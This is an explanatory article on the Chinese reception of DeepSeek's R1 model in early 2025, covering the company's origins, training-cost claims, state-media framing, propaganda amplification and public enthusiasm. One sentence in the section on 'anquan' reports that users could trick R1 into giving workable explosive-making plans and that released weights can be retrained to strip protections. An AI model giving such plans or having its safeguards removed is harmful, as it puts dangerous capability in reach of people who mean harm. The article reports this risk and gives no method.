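# The Chinese reception of DeepSeek as a national triumph

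## DeepSeek and China's place in AI before January 2025

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, in eastern China. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones at mathematics and programming, and let anyone download it for free. A week later DeepSeek's app topped Apple's download chart in the United States, and American technology shares were falling sharply. Chinese state media, officials and ordinary internet users treated R1 as evidence that their country could reach the forefront of a decisive technology despite American efforts to hold it back. Partly because of this pride, government offices and hospitals adopted the model within weeks. Some observers think the pride also made life harder for Chinese people who warn about the dangers of AI and encouraged a Chinese version of American talk about an AI race, but the evidence for these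 two claims is much less clear.

### A hedge fund's laboratory

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, grew up in a small city in Guangdong, the son of a primary school teacher. He studied engineering at Zhejiang University, took a master's degree there in 2010 and never studied abroad. In 2015 he co-founded High-Flyer (幻方), a quantitative hedge fund, which trades on mathematical models instead of human judgement. The fund's portfolio exceeded 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) by the end of 2021, according to a profile in Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper.

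High-Flyer bought AI chips before chatbots made them scarce. Its first supercomputer had 1,100 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models. Its second, a billion-yuan project of 2021, had about 10,000 Nvidia A100s. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, a profile of the fund, the journalist Yu Lili (于丽丽, 2023) cited an estimate that no more than five companies in China owned that many. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It set up DeepSeek the following month.

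When China celebrated DeepSeek in January 2025, the company was a private laboratory funded by High-Flyer, a trading firm. It closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, raising more than $7 billion, with the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL as top backers (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). State-backed institutions joined a second round of nearly $16 billion later that year, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. IT之家 calculated in *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) that Liang still held about 67% of the company afterwards.

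Specialists already knew DeepSeek well. In May 2024 it priced its V2 model at one yuan per million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), about a seventieth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices in response.

### What Liang told Waves

Before R1, Liang had given only two media interviews, both to Waves (暗涌), an outlet belonging to the technology news company 36Kr. Much of what people later wrote about DeepSeek's ideals comes from these interviews. *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek* (Zhao, 2025), a profile for the state broadcaster CGTN, consists largely of excerpts from them.

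In the first interview, in May 2023, Liang described the difference between following and originating mainly as one of cost. He told Yu that replicating an existing model is cheap because a team can work from public papers and open code and succeed in a few tries. Research takes many experiments and comparisons, so it needs more computing power and better people. DeepSeek would replicate GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, while investigating what was still unknown about it. He said the motive was curiosity and that nobody could find a good commercial reason for the work, which had worried the venture capitalists he talked to.

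In the second interview, from July 2024, Liang was responding to the common remark that Chinese AI was a year or two behind American AI when he said that "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation." The newsletter ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translated the interview in full. Liang thought China would always follow if this did not change. He said Chinese firms had grown used to waiting for better hardware and software and had forgotten that someone had to make it. As its economy developed, he argued, China should become a contributor and stop freeriding. He thought V2 had surprised Silicon Valley only because the innovator was a Chinese company.

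Liang mostly blamed domestic causes. He said thirty years of quick money had left Chinese companies with plenty of capital but too little confidence, and he credited "generations of Western-led tech communities" with the progress that China had enjoyed. He presented the United States as an obstacle mainly when asked about fundraising, answering that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. He estimated that the best Chinese developers might need four times the computing power of the best foreign ones: twice as much because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. The interview reads as a criticism of Chinese business at least as much as a claim for Chinese greatness, although the second reading became more common after R1.

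R1 may not have met Liang's own standard of originality. Mu-ming Poo, a prominent neuroscientist in Shanghai, praised it warmly in an interview translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But he called it development "from 1 to 100", at unprecedented speed, rather than an original breakthrough "from 0 to 1". He added that development "from 1 to 100" may matter more.

### What R1 was, and what it cost

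A large language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, and through this training it learns to answer questions, translate and write code. What it learns is stored in billions of numbers called parameters, or weights. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt it. The developer may still keep the training data private, as DeepSeek did.

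A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* how DeepSeek made one. They gave the company's base model, V3, problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for getting the final answer right, without showing it how a person would reason. During training, the first version's score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer as it began to check and revise its own work. It also mixed Chinese and English in ways that were hard to read. The team therefore added training stages, some of which used examples of readable reasoning, to produce R1.

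Staff at OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers denied copying reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that V3's training text came from the web and so contained some AI-written material. Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that he could not entirely rule out copying, but that other laboratories' replications suggested the training method was good enough to work without it.

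The widely quoted cost of under $6 million is for training V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed R1. It comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published a month before R1, which multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The chips were Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had designed with slower connections to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek stated plainly that the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research or trial experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also excluded salaries and was based on rental prices, although DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 chips. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost another $294,000 on 512 chips, CTV News reported when the company disclosed the figure in September 2025.

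The research firm SemiAnalysis put the cost of the whole operation at about $1.6 billion for servers, plus $944 million to run them, for a stock of chips that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer. This estimate is consistent with the $6 million figure, which covers only a single successful training run. An analyst at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, examined the charge that DeepSeek had misreported its training cost and found it implausible. People compared the $6 million with a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training a foundational model had cost "much more" than $100 million. But OpenAI has never published a breakdown, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from Chinese efficiency and how much from accounting.

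### The mood before R1

Around 2021, Chinese leaders were fairly confident in their country's position in AI. Chinese firms dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Communist Party believed that China had caught up with the United States in key areas. That confidence ended when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to a history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, the country was stunned to find itself behind after years of heavy investment. Robin Li, who ran the search company Baidu and launched China's first rival to ChatGPT, said in 2023 that China would never recreate OpenAI's success and that its firms should focus on applications. Liang similarly recalled that investors and big technology companies all thought the gap was too wide to close.

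In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, the US government restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that large models need. As the Carnegie history points out, these export controls looked in late 2022 as if they might destroy Chinese AI. They hurt less than people feared at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia soon designed weaker ones that it could still sell. Washington banned those too in 2023.

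The economy was doing badly as well. Carnegie puts growth in 2022 at 3.1%, the second-lowest figure in at least forty years. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the government then stopped publishing the number for a while. Property developers were defaulting, and some local governments could not pay salaries. The government had been disciplining its technology companies since 2020, including with a $2.8 billion fine for Alibaba, but now it needed them. In April 2023 regulators drafted rules that would have required chatbot makers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of everything their models produced. Scholars and companies objected, and the July version was much softer.

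Carnegie concludes from this that the Party loosens control over technology when it feels weak and tightens it when it feels strong. If that is right, a triumph like R1 should lead to tighter control. Carnegie cautions, though, that in 2025 confidence was rising while the economy remained poor, a combination Chinese AI policy had not faced since it began in earnest in 2017.

The one bright moment came on 29 August 2023, when the telecoms company Huawei, which the United States had cut off from advanced chips several years earlier, began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone without a launch event. The phone contained a capable Chinese-made processor of a kind that the American restrictions should have put out of reach. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary responsible for those restrictions, was visiting China that week, and Chinese internet users shared doctored advertisements showing her as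 Huawei's brand ambassador. The leading Taiwanese manufacturer had been producing chips of the same generation since 2018, but this did little to dampen the enthusiasm. R1 would later follow the same pattern of a quiet release that embarrassed Washington, but it was much closer to the world's best.

### Techno-nationalism and the memory of humiliation

Both episodes stirred what scholars call techno-nationalism, the view that a nation's technology measures and secures its strength, standing and independence. The American political economist Robert Reich popularised the term in 1987, when Washington was worried about Japan. In *当前技术民族主义网络传播的话语表征、社会影响与价值引领*, a Chinese study of how the idea spreads online, Zhang, Yu and Jian (张, 余 and 简, 2025) define it as nationalism in science and technology, in which a nation seeks technological independence or leadership and demands that technical work put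 the national interest first. They distinguish a defensive form, which builds up a country's own abilities, from an offensive one, which holds other countries back, and assign the first to China and the second to the United States. The distinction is useful, but the assignment is also the Chinese government's position, and an American official would describe chip controls as defence.

In China the idea draws on an official account of modern history. Schoolbooks and leaders' speeches describe a "century of humiliation" from the First Opium War, which began in 1839, to the founding of the People's Republic in 1949. During this period, foreign powers with better weapons repeatedly defeated China and took territory from it. Every Chinese pupil knows the phrase that sums up the lesson, 落后就要挨打 ("those who fall behind get beaten"). Zhang and colleagues trace Chinese techno-nationalism to the officials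 who imported Western arms and machinery in the nineteenth century, and argue that American sanctions have revived the old memory. People who have absorbed this history see a technological lag as a danger to the nation, which is why a chip or a language model can matter more in China than outsiders find easy to believe.

Zhang and colleagues think that online techno-nationalism does more harm than good. They complain of websites that mistake quantity for quality and announce that China's new technology has Americans panicking. Their remedies include closer censorship of extreme posts. They concede that they have measured little, so their article is better evidence of how Chinese academics see the phenomenon than of how common it is.

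### Anquan, and three kinds of media

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and in AI policy it can refer to at least three things: keeping a model from producing politically forbidden content, protecting systems and data from attack, or preventing severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with building weapons or a loss of human control. Sun and Zhang (2025) reported in *DeepSeek's success challenges assumptions about Chinese tech companies* that DeepSeek's chatbot declined to answer when asked in January 2025 what happened in Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989, which is an example of *anquan* as content control. Guo and colleagues warned that users could trick R1 into giving workable plans for making explosives, and that anyone could retrain a published model to weaken its protections. These risks also fall under *anquan*, so when a Chinese official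 promises to strengthen AI *anquan*, the promise may have nothing to do with catastrophe. People can even invoke *anquan* to argue for faster development. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese legal scholar, gave an analysis of the 2023 rules a title that Carnegie translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

Chinese media also need to be read with care. *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and its commentaries signal the official line. The state owns the news agency Xinhua and the broadcaster CCTV, including its foreign-language arm CGTN, but the Party's propaganda officials also direct them, and "state media" usually refers to Party and state outlets alike. Commercial outlets such as 36Kr are funded by advertising and investors. They have real freedom to cover companies but very little to cover politics, where the rules largely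 limit them to reprinting approved reports. Countless individual accounts on platforms such as WeChat and Weibo compete for clicks and must also get past the censors. A *People's Daily* commentary on DeepSeek is therefore evidence of what the Party wanted people to think, while a viral WeChat post shows what readers liked and what censors allowed.

### From 20 to 27 January 2025

- Monday 20 January: DeepSeek releases R1 with its weights and a paper explaining the method. Sun and Zhang describe the launch as one "with little fanfare". On the same day Liang speaks at a symposium held by China's premier, Li Qiang, and Donald Trump begins his second term as US president.
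- Tuesday 21 January: Trump announces Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres.
- 22 to 26 January: Engineers and investors abroad test R1 and argue about its cost, while DeepSeek's free app climbs the download charts in China and the United States.
- Monday 27 January: The app is the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, ahead of ChatGPT. Technology shares fall around the world, and two American chipmakers, Nvidia and Broadcom, lose a combined $800 billion in market value in one day, according to NBC New York. In China the Lunar New Year holiday is about to begin.

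## How state media made a product release into a national achievement

For most of the week after 20 January, R1 was news mainly to programmers and the business press. Most people in China had not heard of DeepSeek until the weekend of 25 January, according to the BBC article *How China's 'AI heroes' overcame US curbs to stun Silicon Valley* (Wang and da Silva, 2025). State media took up the story once American newspapers had become alarmed. By late February, Party commentators were citing a private company's model as evidence that the Chinese system worked.

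### From trade news to national news

Early coverage was commercial in tone. About two days after the release, the business news service Yicai Global covered R1 alongside a new model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese start-up, in *Chinese AI Firms Debut New LLMs to Rival OpenAI's Powerful O1*. Yicai reported that DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for its reasoning model o1.

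*Nature* reported on 23 January that R1 had thrilled scientists. CNBC described it the next day as a threat to American dominance, and the *New York Times* wrote that it showed the limits of export controls. On 25 January the Global Times, a nationalist tabloid that belongs to the *People's Daily*, published *Hangzhou-based tech start-up DeepSeek unnerves US with low-costs AI model* (2025), an article based largely on these reports. It also quoted an anonymous post describing Meta's AI department as "in panic mode". Li Baiyang, who teaches intelligence studies at Nanjing University, told the newspaper that American chip restrictions had been ineffective and that China and the United States had plenty of room to cooperate on governing AI. DeepSeek told the newspaper's reporters to read its technical report.

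On Monday evening, with the app at the top of the American chart, CGTN published Zhao's profile of Liang. CGTN introduced DeepSeek as a "mysterious force from the East", a phrase that the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly later attributed to Silicon Valley. The lead picture showed Liang speaking at the premier's symposium, so readers first saw a hedge-fund manager as a guest of the government. Some interview excerpts fit a patriotic profile, such as Liang's remark that China had plenty of suitable candidates for his team. His comments to Waves that innovation needs as little management as possible, and that it is expensive and sometimes wasteful, fit less well. CGTN printed them below an introduction that celebrated a model trained "at a fraction of the cost" of its American rivals.

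Hu Xijin, a retired editor-in-chief of the Global Times who comments on Weibo, was much more outspoken. On 28 January he wrote that DeepSeek "shook the myth of America's invincibility in high tech", according to Bloomberg's *Chinese Cheer DeepSeek as Tech Victory in Face of US Curbs*. The *New York Times* article *Inside China, DeepSeek Provides a National Mic Drop Moment* quoted his prediction that American chip policy "may ultimately backfire on the U.S." Hu also shared an answer in which the chatbot listed six reasons for the fall in Nvidia's shares and concluded that DeepSeek had nothing to do with it. The next day he asked the chatbot to tell him honestly whether DeepSeek had stolen OpenAI's technology, and posted its reply. The Asia Business Daily's *It Feels Like Being Accused of 'Copying Homework'* contrasted his daily promotion of the company with Liang's silence. Hu no longer holds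 a post at the paper, so his comments show what a well-connected nationalist expected to be popular, which may differ from official policy.

The Global Times repeatedly combined scorn for American export controls with offers of cooperation. On 28 January it quoted Ma Zhihua, a telecoms observer, who called DeepSeek's success a failure for the Biden administration's controls and said it created more potential for cooperation than before, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Humble about 'DeepSeek' Success in China?*. The paper's editors developed the argument on 5 February in *DeepSeek proves 'small yard, high fence' cannot hinder innovation* (2025). The title refers to the American policy of tightly guarding a few sensitive technologies. The editors wrote that the policy had pushed China to innovate and had hurt American firms, and they proposed joint work on AI ethics standards, data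 rules and cyberattacks.

These two messages fit together if the aim was to persuade Washington to lift the controls, because a policy that fails and also costs American companies money is easy to give up. But China would have had little reason to want the controls gone if they had really failed, and Liang himself had named the chip bans as DeepSeek's main problem. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives a better explanation. DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips that the original rules still allowed. Former American officials told CSIS that the government had understood this flaw by December 2022 but took most of another year to fix it. R1 is therefore good evidence that the first version of the controls had gaps, but much weaker evidence about the later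 versions.

### An essay written over the holiday

Many officials were away by then for the Lunar New Year holiday, which ran from 28 January to 4 February, according to Bishop's newsletter issue *DeepSeek deep sixes US tech stocks* (2025). The Communist Party's publicity department in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, worked through the holiday. Its staff wrote an essay for their WeChat account on 28 January. They published it the next day and it soon passed 100,000 reads, Reuters reported in *DeepSeek's global success received by Chinese with pride and glee* (2025). Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese politics, translated the essay in *Official provincial commentary on DeepSeek* (2025).

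People who follow Chinese politics had two reasons to notice. In November 2022, just before China abandoned its strict COVID-19 measures, the same account had published a viral essay arguing that people should come before epidemic control. Xi Jinping had also led the Party in Zhejiang from 2002 to 2007.

The officials began by praising DeepSeek for matching American performance on weaker chips, and wrote that containment "cannot halt China's technological progress". But they wanted the public to be moderate in its pride. They complained that Chinese people swing between believing the country is "light-years ahead" and believing it is "decades behind", said neither view was rational, and pointed out that no country leads in everything. Reuters quoted them as urging readers to leave "the narrow prism of triumphalism", while Pekingnology translated what appears to be the same line as a call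 to transcend "a narrow, competitive mindset". The first is a warning against gloating and the second a warning against rivalry, so the choice of translation affects how conciliatory the department sounds.

The officials also had practical aims. They noted that more than half of DeepSeek's team were about 30 or younger, and argued for giving young researchers more responsibility and making it easier to move between universities, institutes and companies. They ended by promoting Zhejiang as a good place for long-term investment.

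State media misreported V3's $5.576 million training cost as R1's and said it was less than a tenth of what OpenAI had supposedly spent on GPT-4o. Xinhua compared the same figure with $100 million for GPT-4o, according to The Sunday Guardian's *What Chinese media and experts are saying on AI disruptor DeepSeek*.

### Four claims that kept returning

In late January and February, state outlets made roughly the same four claims about DeepSeek. One was that American sanctions had been defeated, or had even helped. The Global Times called this the paradox of "sanctions driving innovation".

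Another claim was that China had done it with homegrown talent, which the Zhejiang officials illustrated with the ages of DeepSeek's staff. CSIS broadly agrees, finding that DeepSeek's technical team appears to have studied and trained almost entirely in China. More loosely, the Xinmin Evening News in Shanghai celebrated the product itself. On 18 February it called DeepSeek 国货之光, roughly "the pride of Chinese-made goods", in an article about a computing centre that had rushed to host the model.

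State outlets also contrasted Chinese openness with American monopoly. China Daily, the government's main English-language newspaper, pointed out on 4 February that DeepSeek's app was free while OpenAI kept its models private and charged monthly fees. The comparison was fair, but several commentators presented openness as a national trait when it was DeepSeek's own choice.

Finally, state media presented DeepSeek as a gift to the developing world. Xin (2025), a commentator who writes regularly for state outlets, called it "a blueprint for nations lacking the luxury of Silicon Valley's infrastructure" in *DeepSeek and Chinese model*, published on 10 March. Xinhua's coverage also reached some developing countries directly, as when the Ugandan news outlet The Independent republished the agency's explainer *Why is Chinese AI startup DeepSeek shaking up the tech world?* (2025).

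Much of the evidence came from foreigners. Praise from an American competitor might well persuade readers who would discount Xinhua's own claims. In another copy of the explainer, carried by LINE Today, Xinhua quoted the American bank Morgan Stanley and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had called the V3 report "very nice and detailed". The Zhejiang officials and the Global Times both quoted Jim Fan, a scientist at Nvidia, who wrote that a company outside the United States was keeping OpenAI's original mission alive.

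Some state media coverage was more restrained. On 10 February, China Daily published *Rise of DeepSeek sheds light on Chinese AI path* (2025), which described the model as "standing on the shoulders of giants" because it drew on technology from many countries. But three days earlier, the same newspaper had published *DeepSeek reaffirms China's continuous rise* (Gosset, 2025), which argued that DeepSeek disproved the idea that China's power had peaked.

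### The *People's Daily* in Chinese and in Italian

Emma Lupano, who studies Chinese media at the University of Cagliari, tested whether the Party tells this story differently at home and abroad. In *Narrating DeepSeek to the Self and the Other* (*Asiatische Studien*, 2025), she compared the Chinese website of the *People's Daily* with its Italian edition, *Quotidiano del Popolo*. She searched both sites for "DeepSeek" over two months and collected 27 Chinese commentaries (about 65,000 characters) and 15 Italian articles (about 5,200 words). She included news reports in the Italian sample because that site published so few opinion pieces.

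For the Chinese texts, Lupano used software to find terms that appeared unusually often compared with a large sample of Chinese web pages from 2017, then read the passages containing them. The top term was "Chinese-style modernisation", a Party slogan, closely followed by "non-state economy", meaning private business. Both reflect the politics of the time. On 17 February Xi had met the heads of leading private companies, including Liang, and many of the commentaries elaborated on what he told them.

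DeepSeek had only a small part in these articles, and only the first, on 6 February, dwelt on its technology and staff. Other commentators treated the company as one of six young Hangzhou firms, including a robot maker and a video-game studio, that Chinese internet users called the "six little dragons". One praised the young people at these firms who "debug models on the subway". Another wrote on 18 February that the six showed that Chinese companies and the Chinese people could "lead the world" in the most advanced fields. A third wrote a month later that the Communist Party had mastered the "key" to an innovative China. The commentaries thus extended credit for the company's success to its city, then to the Chinese people and finally to the Party. Lupano had found a similar pattern in coverage of the Chinese retailer Suning's purchase of the football club Inter Milan.

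The Chinese commentators were also surprisingly modest about the country's rank. They called China a "major country" (大国) in science today and reserved "strong country" (强国) for the future. Lupano thinks this modesty plays down China's ambitions and gives the Party an unfinished task that justifies its rule. The commentators disclaimed any wish for "global scientific and technological dominance" and described DeepSeek's models and its neighbours' inventions as public goods that could benefit every country. But they repeatedly wrote of China promoting, helping and empowering other developing countries, which Lupano argues undermines China's claim to be one of them.

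The Italian edition was more dramatic. On 31 January it reported that DeepSeek had shaken the "invincibility" of the American technology industry, using military language that the Chinese commentators avoided. A few days later it described Nvidia's decision to offer DeepSeek's models as a strategic acknowledgement of DeepSeek's ability. It often quoted foreign admirers, while only one of the 27 Chinese commentators did so. Both editions attacked American "high walls", barely mentioned Liang and treated the achievement as China's. Lupano concludes that the Party's media were more assertive abroad than at home.

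This is probably right about the *People's Daily*, but her material cannot fully separate the effect of the audience from the effect of the type of article. A news report about a stock market crash will usually be more exciting than a commentary on private enterprise written in March. Her search also picked up commentaries that mentioned DeepSeek only in passing, and recent Party slogans would stand out in almost any official text compared with web pages from 2017. Other Chinese-language outlets were less restrained, as Hu's posts show, and more willing to write about the founder. On 24 February, Xinmin Weekly ran a long profile of Liang as a geek who still reads papers and writes code every day. It quoted his remark that he had become a "catfish" by accident, a Chinese business idiom for a newcomer who spurs sluggish competitors into action.

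### Accounts that amplified the launch

The Chinese state also pushed the story on social media. Graphika, a New York firm that tracks influence campaigns, found that the accounts of Chinese diplomats, embassies and state media had amplified coverage of the launch and promoted the idea that DeepSeek challenged American dominance, both on X, Facebook and Instagram and on the Chinese platforms Weibo and Toutiao. Graphika gave its findings to Reuters, which published them on 30 January as *Chinese state-linked accounts hyped DeepSeek AI launch ahead of US stock rout*.

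Graphika saw a small spike in discussion on X comparing DeepSeek with ChatGPT right after 20 January, then a much larger rise that began on Friday 24 January and continued through the weekend. The firm also found a pro-China video on a YouTube channel that behaved like those in Shadow Play, a covert network of at least 30 channels that Australian researchers had identified in 2023. Graphika noted only this resemblance, and most of the activity Reuters described came from accounts openly tied to the state.

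Graphika's findings do not support the idea that these accounts helped cause the crash, though the headline could give readers that impression. Reuters did not say how many accounts were involved, estimate how many people saw the posts or compare them with what ordinary users were writing. The large rise on X began a day after *Nature*'s report and on the same day as CNBC's, while engineers were testing the model themselves, so it would probably have happened without any embassy's help. *Social media* (2025), from the German news service Table.Media, describes the activity as apparently coordinated. That is plausible, since Chinese embassies routinely repeat one another's messages, but one would also expect similar posts if officials had simply noticed good news. Graphika sells subscriptions to a service that monitors Chinese state influence, so it has some interest in making such campaigns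 look important.

### Was the release timed for Trump's inauguration?

Gregory Allen of CSIS, who used to work on AI policy at the Pentagon, told the BBC that DeepSeek had deliberately released R1 on the day Trump took office. He said the timing and messaging conveyed "exactly what the Chinese government wants everybody to think", that export controls do not work and America no longer leads.

Some analysts quoted in *DeepSeek isn't China's only new AI model* (Lim, 2025), a Fortune article, described that month's burst of Chinese releases as "coordinated psyops" (psychological operations) to counter recent American announcements, chiefly the Stargate data-centre plan. R1 can't have been a response to Stargate, because it came out the day before Trump announced the plan. MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, had released its new models about a week before R1. CSIS dismisses a different "psyop"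 theory, that DeepSeek made up its results, as "simply false", because Western researchers have reproduced them.

Allen's narrower claim is harder to settle. The best evidence for it is that Liang met the premier on the day of the release, so at least some people in the central government already knew about DeepSeek. But Liang was there to comment on a government report, which does not show that anyone in Beijing chose the release date. Wang and da Silva report no evidence from Allen beyond the coincidence and the messaging.

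The timing of R1's release may also have an ordinary explanation. DeepSeek had shown a preview of R1 in November 2024 and promised an open release without giving a date, according to *Reasoning Revealed* and *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, two articles from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Chinese companies often hurry to finish work before the Lunar New Year holiday, and Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax all released models in the same few weeks. Even Chinese state media did not agree on which foreign event to link with R1. In *锚定AI普惠"新坐标* (2025), the Global Times' Chinese website linked it with the opening of the World Economic Forum in Davos, also on 20 January.

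State media's behaviour also makes a planned campaign less likely. If the government had wanted R1 to humiliate Trump on his first day, its newspapers would probably have had something ready. Five days later, the *Global Times* was still compiling foreign reports, and the *People's Daily* website did not publish a commentary naming DeepSeek until 6 February, although the Lunar New Year holiday accounts for much of that delay. Allen's claim about the messaging is better supported, because state outlets did spread the idea that export controls had failed, but they seem to have been reacting to R1's success rather than following a plan.

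DeepSeek did little to help state media. On 13 February the Party secretary of Zhejiang held a technology symposium with Alibaba Cloud, the robot maker Unitree and other local firms, but DeepSeek was not on the list. In *Did DeepSeek turn down a government invite?* (2025), the consultancy Trivium China guessed that the company had declined. At the end of the month CGTN sent a reporter to Hangzhou for *Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, 2025), a segment on how DeepSeek had ignited an "AI+" revolution. DeepSeek's staff still could not talk about their latest products, so Liu presented the segment from outside the building.

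## What the Chinese public said, and how it has been measured

The Lunar New Year holiday gave millions of Chinese people a week off just as DeepSeek became famous. They asked the app about everything from Donald Trump's tariffs to their private lives, Krolicki reported in the Reuters article *How should China respond to Trump?*. Expressions of delight were loud and easy to find, but researchers who tried to measure how many people shared that delight got quite different answers depending on where they looked.

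### Hashtags about American panic

On the evening of Monday 27 January, four of the ten most popular topics on Weibo concerned DeepSeek, according to *Inside China, DeepSeek Provides a National Mic Drop Moment*. More than a dozen related hashtags were trending early that week, McCarthy reported for CNN in *China celebrates DeepSeek's breakout AI success as tech race heats up*. One of them, "DeepSeek overturns the US stocks overnight", had tens of millions of views. Another was "DeepSeek makes Meta panic". A comment with more than a thousand likes predicted that even the most powerful old guard might fall overnight.

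Much of the public reaction was pleasure at American discomfort. ThePrint's *DeepSeek is the dawn of a new world order, say the Chinese* (2025) reports that "Americans are anxious" was a trending hashtag. When DeepSeek reported a large cyberattack and limited new registrations to Chinese phone numbers, users blamed American internet addresses in another hashtag. One user wrote that the United States was resorting to underhanded tactics because it could not win, and compared this to Trump raising tariffs whenever he faced defeat.

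Many of the people reading these hashtags had probably never used DeepSeek. ThePrint cites Chinese estimates of just over 3 million downloads between the app's launch on 11 January and 26 January, while a single hashtag drew tens of millions of views. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one person can view a hashtag many times, but the gap is large.

Curiosity spread far beyond programmers. Caixin Global (2025) cites an analysis by the research firm Aletheia Capital, which found that searches related to DeepSeek on Baidu outranked searches for the New Year celebrations. People don't search to impress anyone, so this is better evidence of wide interest than a trending topic is, but it doesn't show whether they were proud.

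### Guoyun, and what Feng Ji wrote

The word *guoyun* (国运), "national destiny" or "national fortune", caught on as a description of DeepSeek. It comes from an old cosmology that linked a dynasty's fate to patterns in the heavens, and it used to appear mainly in the dialogue of costume dramas, according to *DeepSeek and Destiny*, an essay for ChinaTalk by Afra, a Chinese writer and podcaster who has worked in the technology industry. Afra traces its use for DeepSeek to Feng Ji, the producer of the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, whom she quotes as calling DeepSeek a "national destiny-level technological achievement".

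Feng did use the phrase in his Weibo post of 26 January, but he wrote that DeepSeek was "possibly" (可能) such an achievement, and the English version omits that qualifier. Zhou Hongyi, who chairs the security software company Qihoo 360, then described DeepSeek as a key player in a Chinese "AI Avengers Team", and headline writers asked whether DeepSeek could really change the nation's destiny. One of the Weibo users quoted by McCarthy applied the word to Liang's achievements.

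Feng popularised *guoyun* in this context, but the term was already in political use. Xi Jinping told a conference of scientists in 2018 that reform "concerns national destiny", and a *People's Daily* article in 2024 used similar words about cultural confidence. Officials use it to mean something like the country's long-term prospects. Internet users partly restored the older, more superstitious meaning. Under the tag "AI mysticism" (AI玄学), they asked DeepSeek to work out their *bazi*, a traditional horoscope based on time of birth. Afra calls this the most popular use of the model on Chinese social media, but gives no figures.

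On New Year's Eve a fake reply from Liang to the *guoyun* talk also spread widely. The writer, posing as Liang, said that DeepSeek had stood on the shoulders of giants and merely added "a few more screws" to China's language models, and that the real national destiny lay in stubborn people who kept building. Liang had said nothing in public, but many people believed the text was his and passed it on. Afra thinks it appealed to readers because it was humble, free of aggressive nationalism, and expressed values they wanted Chinese technologists to have. If so, the mocking hashtags give a rather one-sided picture of the mood.

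### A village with 10,000 visitors a day

The real Liang spent New Year's Eve in Mililing, the farming village in Guangdong where he grew up. A red banner there hailed him as "hometown pride", the South China Morning Post reported in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng gets hero's welcome in Lunar New Year hometown* (2025). The village has about 700 residents, and on some days of the holiday up to 10,000 tourists visited, according to Onmanorama (2025), an Indian news site. They looked at Liang's grandfather's four-storey house, and some took home stones, soil and leaves. Feng shui masters came to study how the position of the family home might explain his success.

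The local government then paid to renovate the village. It planted trees, widened roads and demolished buildings, which delighted residents, according to Yan in *Hometown of DeepSeek founder becomes tourist hotspot, renovations paid by government*. The crowds show that enthusiasm for Liang reached well beyond Weibo, though some visitors were simply curious or hoped to share his luck. The figure of 10,000 is also a round number, from a holiday week when much of China was travelling anyway.

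### The other successes of that winter

People rarely talked about DeepSeek alone. The animated film *Ne Zha 2*, based on a Chinese myth, came out over the holiday and overtook Disney and Pixar's *Inside Out 2* as the highest-grossing animated film ever. Robots made by Unitree, another Hangzhou company, performed in the Spring Festival Gala, the state broadcaster's New Year's Eve variety show. Earlier in January, Americans who expected to lose TikTok had joined the Chinese app Xiaohongshu in large numbers, where they met Chinese users directly. Afra describes all this as one wave of cultural euphoria and notes that patriotic ticket-buying helped the film. *National Treasures on the Big Screen* (2025), an article for the Asian Studies Association of Australia, also connects the film with techno-nationalism.

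This makes DeepSeek's effect harder to measure. Someone who felt more confident about China in February 2025 might have been thinking of R1, the film, the robots or all three.

Afra's explanation for the depth of this feeling starts with the pandemic. During the "zero-Covid" lockdowns she could not see her parents for two years, a cousin broke down after three months confined to a university dormitory, and friends lost relatives who did not get treatment in time. Many Chinese people wanted to emigrate, and she wondered whether she would ever go back. She calls *guoyun* "therapeutic" and thinks it offered people who had been through this a story in which their troubles were part of a larger success.

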